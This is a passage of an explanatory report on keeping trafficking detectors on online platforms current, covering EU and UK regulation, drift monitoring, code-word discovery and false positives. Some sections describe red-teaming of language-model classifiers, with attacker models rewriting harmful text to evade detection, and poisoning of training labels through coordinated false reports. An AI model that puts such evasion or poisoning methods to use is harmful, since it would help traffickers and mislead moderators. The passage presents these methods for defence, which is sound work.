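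The DSA does not require companies to publish recall for wildlife, drugs or weapons. Auditors check whether a company has met its obligations under the DSA, and the company can report an overall error rate without separating out trafficking. The DSA also rules out any general obligation to monitor everything users post.

Giving researchers access to platform data could fill part of the gap. Verdict reported that approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from the largest platforms since 29 October 2025. A team could ask for a random sample of animal listings, including those already removed, which would avoid the main flaw in Avaaz's sample. But the research must concern risks within the EU, so a study of Indonesian sellers and buyers might not qualify.

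In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission said that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access to public data. It also found that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The Commission later announced binding commitments from Meta on reporting and appeals in *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), Meta has four months to make its reporting tools reachable within two clicks, instead of 11 to 20, and to offer categories that include illegal goods. These changes may increase reports, so a rise in early 2027 wouldn't by itself mean that trafficking had grown.

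On 3 December 2026, the Commission made a further preliminary finding against Meta, over scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises the company for failing to assess scammers' known tactics properly and to adapt its measures against fake accounts, and calls for effective proactive detection. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The case doesn't concern trafficking, but the same duties to assess and reduce risk apply to illegal sales.

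Britain is moving towards more explicit expectations for detection. On 16 November 2026, the government laid before Parliament a new code on proactive technologies, written by the communications regulator Ofcom, and amendments to four existing codes. The minister's statement, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), names child sexual abuse, grooming, terrorism and "other serious illegal harms". Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) has a similar focus. The Online Safety Act treats drug and weapon offences as priorities, but that does not amount to a code recommending automated detection of drug or weapon listings. The new code and the amendments were still drafts in early December.

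The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, to resist attempts to manipulate their output, and to come with instructions that state their accuracy. These systems include software that police use to profile people while detecting or investigating crimes. A tool that links accounts and ranks suspected sellers could qualify, while one that only recognises ivory in photographs might not. The requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for police uses. A police force buying such a tool should check when they now take effect, but it can already write the same requirements into its contract, along with an adaptive test and the right to see the results.

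## Keeping a detector up to date

A disguise that works stays useful to sellers until the platform releases a detector that catches it. Maintenance aims to shorten that period, and each update has six steps:

1. Notice that the detector is missing more illegal listings or wrongly flagging more lawful ones.
2. Find out what changed, such as a new code word or a new kind of picture.
3. Label examples of the new form, along with lawful listings that resemble it.
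4. Update the detector.
5. Retest it on old cases, recent listings and new attempts to evade it.
6. Release it, preferably to a small share of traffic first.

### How long an update takes

The published times for updating a detector come from other kinds of content. Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* (2021) reports that collecting and labelling examples of a new type of harmful content typically took several months. Meta's newer system started with more general knowledge and needed far fewer examples. According to an article reprinted by Machine Learning Times, it cut the time to automate a new rule from about six months to about six weeks. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks up relevant examples for a language model to use when judging an advertisement. The system lets Google act on a new kind of violation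 within days.

Suppose a seller needs one week to find a new disguise, and each disguise works until the platform updates its detector. If the update takes *T* weeks, the seller can trade freely for *T* / (*T* + 1) of the time.

| Time to update | Share of time the seller trades freely | New disguises needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 96% | About 2 |
| Six weeks | 86% | About 7 |
| Three days | 30% | About 37 |

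Faster updates also make it harder for buyers to keep up, since they have to learn each new disguise. But the calculation leaves out the time the platform takes to notice a disguise, which may be longer than all the other steps.

Labelling can also be slow. *A Language Model-Driven Semi-Supervised Ensemble Framework for Illicit Market Detection* (2025) describes labelling dark-web content as time-consuming, costly and dependent on expert knowledge. The professional moderators who worked for Jian and colleagues each labelled about 100 texts a day, so one person would need 30 working days to label 3,000. Stringham and colleagues, however, labelled bird advertisements much faster.

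### Changing the rules without retraining

A platform can save time by keeping its rules outside the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model, released in October 2025, that reads a written policy together with each post. An analyst can change what the model looks for by editing the policy. OpenAI suggests using it for new or changing harms, and where labelled examples are scarce, but its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate, and that the model can be slow and costly to run.

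A language model may also fail to follow the new policy. *GMP* (2026), a test of more than 20 models, found that they struggled when changed rules contradicted what they had learned in training. That could matter when a common pet species comes under trade controls for the first time.

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written policy with a library of 40,000 labelled posts that serve as precedents. A model summarises each new post and quotes its most suspicious phrases, and software finds the 16 most similar precedents. Each precedent that is similar enough votes for its own label, and the post gets the label with the most votes. If no precedent is similar enough, a person reviews the post. Precedents with only subtle signs of harm need a closer match before they can vote, which protects innocent posts from being flagged.

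Staff change the rules by adding or relabelling precedents. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which received a different label after a policy change. The system was more accurate than the alternatives both before and after the change. If it worked as well for illegal trade, an analyst could add a newly confirmed listing as a precedent the same day. A listing with a completely new disguise might match no precedent and so go to a human reviewer, but many unusual lawful listings might too.

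### Noticing a change

A platform can automatically compare recent posts with older ones. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this with five monitors and updates its detector if any one of them passes its threshold. The researchers tested it on toxic comments that already had correct labels. In the first test, a detector trained on older comments from one collection of sites judged newer ones. In the second, it judged a different collection, DynaHate, which people had written to be hard for detectors.

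| Monitor | What it compares | Newer comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall wording | Frequencies of short character sequences | No alert | No alert |
| Identity attacks | How common and severe attacks on people's identity are | Alert | No data |
| Uncertainty | How unsure the detector is | No alert | Alert |
| Predicted toxicity | Average score and share of comments flagged | No alert | Alert |
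| Missed toxicity | Share of all comments that are toxic but not flagged | Alert | Alert |

The monitor for overall wording never raised an alert, even though the detector was missing more toxic comments in both tests. A trafficking detector could have the same problem, because a new code word for one species would hardly change the language of a whole marketplace. A platform could separately monitor high-risk categories such as parrots or gun accessories.

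Using several monitors also produces more false alarms. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in any week, at least one would go off in about 23% of weeks. Someone should therefore look at the listings after an alert, before the platform pays for new labels.

After an alert, DriftGuard retrains its detector on 800 recent comments:

- 35% are toxic comments that the detector is likely to miss.
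- 25% are identity attacks that it is likely to miss.
- 25% are harmless comments that it is likely to flag.
- 15% are comments about which it is most uncertain.

Xin and colleagues compared this with retraining on 800 random comments, half of them toxic.

| Test | Recall without an update | Random examples | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer comments | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DynaHate | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

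Recall improved in both tests, but some of the improvement may have come from changing the score at which the detector flags a comment. After each update, Xin and colleagues used recent comments to reset that threshold, aiming for a recall of 0.85. They did not test resetting the threshold without retraining.

The higher recall on DynaHate came with more false positives. Based on the published recall and accuracy, the detector wrongly flagged about 63% of harmless comments before the update and 71% afterwards. On the newer comments, the rate stayed at about 21%.

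The benefit of choosing examples carefully is also uncertain because some of the results conflict. The share of all comments that are toxic and missed should equal

(1 − recall) × share of comments that are toxic.

This holds for the original detector and the one retrained on chosen examples, but not for the one retrained on random examples. If the published share of comments missed by the randomly retrained detector is correct, its recall was about 0.90 on the newer comments and 0.86 on DynaHate, higher than that of the detector retrained on chosen examples.

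On a live marketplace, reviewers would also have to label a much larger pool of listings before DriftGuard could choose its 800 examples, because it needs labels both to choose them and to measure missed toxicity. Illegal listings are rare, so a random pool of 3,000 might contain only a few. Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes for immediate labels, such as delayed reviews and disagreement between models, but they did not test these substitutes or adversaries who respond to updates.

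### Finding new code words

Once a platform knows that something has changed, software can suggest which words to investigate. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, developed a method that needs only a list of known terms and a large collection of posts:

1. Software finds sentences that contain a known term, such as "heroin", and hides the term.
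2. The language model BERT predicts which words could fill the gap.
3. The software discards sentences that reveal too little, keeping only those where a known term is among the model's top five predictions.
4. It ranks other words by how well they fit the remaining gaps.
5. For each likely code word, classifiers set aside innocent uses and then guess which known term it stands for.

In a test on 1.27 million Reddit posts about drugs and dark-web markets, five of the top ten suggestions and 36 of the top 100 were known drug slang. For weapons, four of the top ten and 20 of the top 100 were correct. These figures slightly understate performance because some suggestions counted as wrong were real slang missing from the reference list.

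The software was less successful at working out what the words meant. Its first guess was right for 20% of drug terms and 33% of weapon terms, compared with 3% and 11% by chance. Zhu and colleagues intended moderators to use the method to find and interpret new terms.

Later methods classify each use of a word by its context. Song and colleagues compared the two approaches on Reddit sentences that contained none of the listed drug names. Their detector had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.62, compared with 0.59 and 0.26 for a word list produced by Zhu and colleagues' method. One reason for the difference is that the older method can produce only words in BERT's fixed vocabulary, which left out even some ordinary medicine names.

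Song and colleagues' detector started with 46 drug names. Adding 18 terms that it had correctly found raised recall only from 0.620 to 0.624, while using only 23 of the original names cut recall to 0.34. A reasonably broad starting list therefore seems to matter more than repeatedly adding terms the detector finds, at least in that collection.

Analysts still have to decide which suggestions are useful, and they make mistakes too. Two researchers working with Carpenter and colleagues independently labelled 2,000 tweets as related to opioids, unrelated or unclear. Their agreement was 0.56, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them also missed a reference to a drug company that all four language models had caught. Song and colleagues' annotators agreed more closely, at about 0.86, but their task was easier to define, and they had written guidelines from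 a trial round. A platform could also write its guidelines after a trial round and have two people label difficult listings.

Local-language experts can provide knowledge that the software lacks. For example, reading the price codes in the Jakarta animal groups requires knowing the values of Indonesian banknotes. An expert can also tell whether an unfamiliar word is a disguise, ordinary trade jargon or the name of an animal in a regional language. Analysts should record the date, place and kind of goods for each term, because the same word may be harmless elsewhere.

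### Training on disguised examples

A developer can also train a detector on new disguises before sellers use them. Jian and colleagues found that training on ordinary moderation data barely improved resistance to rewriting, so the training examples probably need to include disguises. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) presents a model that Alibaba trained partly on texts with hidden harmful meanings.

Alibaba tested Yuvion against software that rewrites harmful texts to get them past a detector. The score is the share of rewrites that get through multiplied by how much of their meaning survives, so lower is better. The larger version of Yuvion scored 20.6%, compared with 27.7% for the Qwen model it was built from and 22.3% for GPT-5.4.

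| Category | Original Qwen model | Yuvion |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising that draws users elsewhere | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| Pornography | 35.3% | 16.8% |
| Abuse | 17.5% | 16.7% |
| Spam | 29.3% | 29.1% |
| Gambling and fraud | 40.9% | 33.7% |

All these results come from the model's maker, which also built the test. Yuvion's training combined disguised texts with safety policies, expert examples and reinforcement learning. The ablation study, which removes parts of the training to measure their effect, covers domain knowledge and tool use but not the disguised texts, so the improvement can't be credited to those texts alone. Drug trafficking appears only in a case study with three versions of one request, too few to estimate an evasion rate.

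The effect on false positives is also unclear. Yuvion wrongly flagged 0.18% of ordinary, harmless instructions, down from 2.91% for the original model. But those instructions are much easier to judge than listings for bone carvings or empty gun cases. On a fixed test of spam, Yuvion's F1 score fell from 75.7% to 57.2%. Its developers say scores in this category are unstable because some normal e-commerce posts look like spam. Such a model could have the same problem on a marketplace.

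Alibaba describes a continuing cycle in which an attacker model looks for disguises that get past the current detector, and the successful ones become training examples. Corrections by human operators and errors found in quality checks also lead to further training. The developers expect each cycle to make the detector harder to evade, but they don't compare successive cycles in their main results.

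A platform could use its red team's listings in the same way, but it should keep some out of training so that the next test includes listings the detector hasn't seen. It should also pair each disguised listing with similar lawful ones. If every listing for a gun case in the training data is really an offer to sell a gun, the detector may learn to flag all gun cases.

### Combined signals, random checks and old rules

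A platform can also make each new disguise less useful by using several signals. Suppose a text detector and an image detector each find 80% of illegal listings and wrongly flag 0.5% of lawful ones, and their errors are independent.

| What triggers a flag | Recall | Lawful listings flagged | Recall if sellers defeat the text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector alone | 80% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Either detector | 96% | 1.0% | 80% |
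| Both detectors | 64% | 0.0025% | 0% |

Requiring both detectors to agree protects lawful sellers, but a trafficker then has to evade only one of them. Flagging a listing when either detector responds is harder to evade but doubles false positives. A platform could send a listing to human review if either detector flags it, and remove it automatically only if both do. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so the benefits of combining them will be smaller than in the table. The most useful signals to include are usually those that sellers need to attract buyers.

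Random checks limit how long a successful disguise can protect a seller. If reviewers check a random 2% of selling accounts every week, an account has about a 41% chance of being checked at least once in six months. On a platform with 100,000 selling accounts, this means 2,000 reviews a week, or about 170 hours of work at five minutes each. The checks also produce labels that don't depend on what the detector flags.

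Old rules are worth keeping because sellers may return to an earlier disguise when the platform stops looking for it, as Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammers did. For the same reason, training data should include older disguises as well as recent ones. But errors add up as a platform keeps more rules. If each of 50 rules wrongly flags 0.01% of lawful listings, together they could flag up to 0.5%. A platform can measure each rule's precision regularly and use the less precise rules only to suggest listings for review.

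### Learning from the wrong examples

A detector retrained only on the listings it catches will keep missing the kinds it missed before. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examined posts on the social network Bluesky that were similar in meaning to ones the platform had already moderated. Human annotators judged nearly 35% of these similar posts unsafe, although the platform had not acted on them. The figure applies only to posts selected this way, but it shows the danger of treating everything a platform left up as harmless. A trafficking detector trained on such data would learn to ignore illegal listings because some would be mislabeled as lawful.

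To avoid this, a platform can train on labels from the same independent sources that a fair test needs, such as random samples of unflagged listings. It should treat unflagged listings that no one has checked as unlabelled.

People can also plant misleading data. A trader might falsely report a lawful competitor, or a group might coordinate reports or appeals to influence what the detector learns. The trafficking studies don't establish how often this happens, but any system that retrains on users' reports is exposed to it. Several precautions would reduce the risk:

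- A report or appeal becomes a training label only after a reviewer has confirmed it.
- No single account or group of linked accounts can supply more than a small share of the examples.
- The platform records where each label came from, so that it can remove bad ones and retrain.
- A test set that users can't influence has to confirm that each update is an improvement.

Lu and colleagues' library makes some of this easier, because reviewers can see which precedents decided a case and correct them individually.

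### People who are wrongly flagged

Each update can also change who is wrongly flagged. Lawful sellers of captive-bred animals, old carvings or gun accessories are at risk because their listings resemble the ones the platform is trying to catch. A wrongful removal may lose them a sale, a wrongful ban may put them out of business, and a mistaken referral to police could do more harm than either.

Speakers of minority languages face additional risks. Xin and colleagues cite research showing that detectors of abusive language can wrongly flag text in dialect more often than other text. The article reprinted by Machine Learning Times describes concerns inside Facebook that its moderation was inadequate for languages spoken in Pakistan and Ethiopia, and that it lacked training data for Arabic dialects. These examples don't concern trafficking, but a trafficking detector trained on few examples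 in a language could also misread ordinary words, and the platform might have no reviewer able to notice the mistake.

People who discuss drug harm use many of the same words as sellers. One tweet in Carpenter and colleagues' collection warned that illicit fentanyl was dangerous and had no place on the streets. All four language models correctly labelled it as related to opioids, but a trade detector that treated every opioid-related post as an offer would remove it. The detector built by Song and colleagues also flagged conversations about alcohol and caffeine, and they note that posts about prescription medicines often don't reveal whether the use is lawful. Training data for a drug detector should therefore include warnings, requests for help, news and patients' conversations, all labelled as lawful.

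### A ceiling on false positives

A platform can limit these harms by deciding, before it trains an update, what share of lawful listings the detector may wrongly flag. It then sets the threshold to find as many illegal listings as possible without exceeding that share. DriftGuard instead aimed for a fixed recall on toxic comments, and false positives on DynaHate rose.

The ceiling has to apply to each language and type of seller as well as to the whole platform. Suppose 95% of lawful listings are in the main language and the detector wrongly flags 0.05% of them, while it wrongly flags 1% of those in a minority language. The overall rate is

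0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.0975%.

This would satisfy a ceiling of 0.1%, although speakers of the minority language are 20 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The platform therefore has to run the earlier check separately for each group, using 3,000 random lawful listings from that group. For groups with too few listings, the platform can use human review instead of automatic removal.

A strict ceiling will sometimes delay an update that catches a new disguise. The platform can still release the update as a tool for reviewers while it collects more lawful examples. It can also run the new version beside the old one, without acting on the new version's results, and examine the listings that the two classify differently.

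### Appeals

Even under a low ceiling, the platform will remove some lawful listings, and sellers can appeal to get them back. For an appeal to work, the platform has to tell them in the notice which rule the listing appeared to break and what evidence would help, such as a breeding certificate. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the case, with help from a speaker of the seller's language. The platform can suspend penalties against the account during the appeal, unless there is other evidence of serious crime.

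Successful appeals also provide examples of what the detector gets wrong, but they are a poor measure of its error rate. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 listings in each of two languages. If 40 sellers appeal in the main language and only 10 in the other, and all of them win, the platform learns of only 50 of its 200 mistakes. It might conclude that the detector makes four times as many errors in the main language, when the numbers are equal. Checking a random sample of removed listings would correct that impression.

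When a reviewer restores a listing, the platform can add it to the regression tests so that developers notice if a later version flags it again. If several appeals about the same word or kind of goods succeed, the platform should suspend the rule responsible without waiting for the next round of training.
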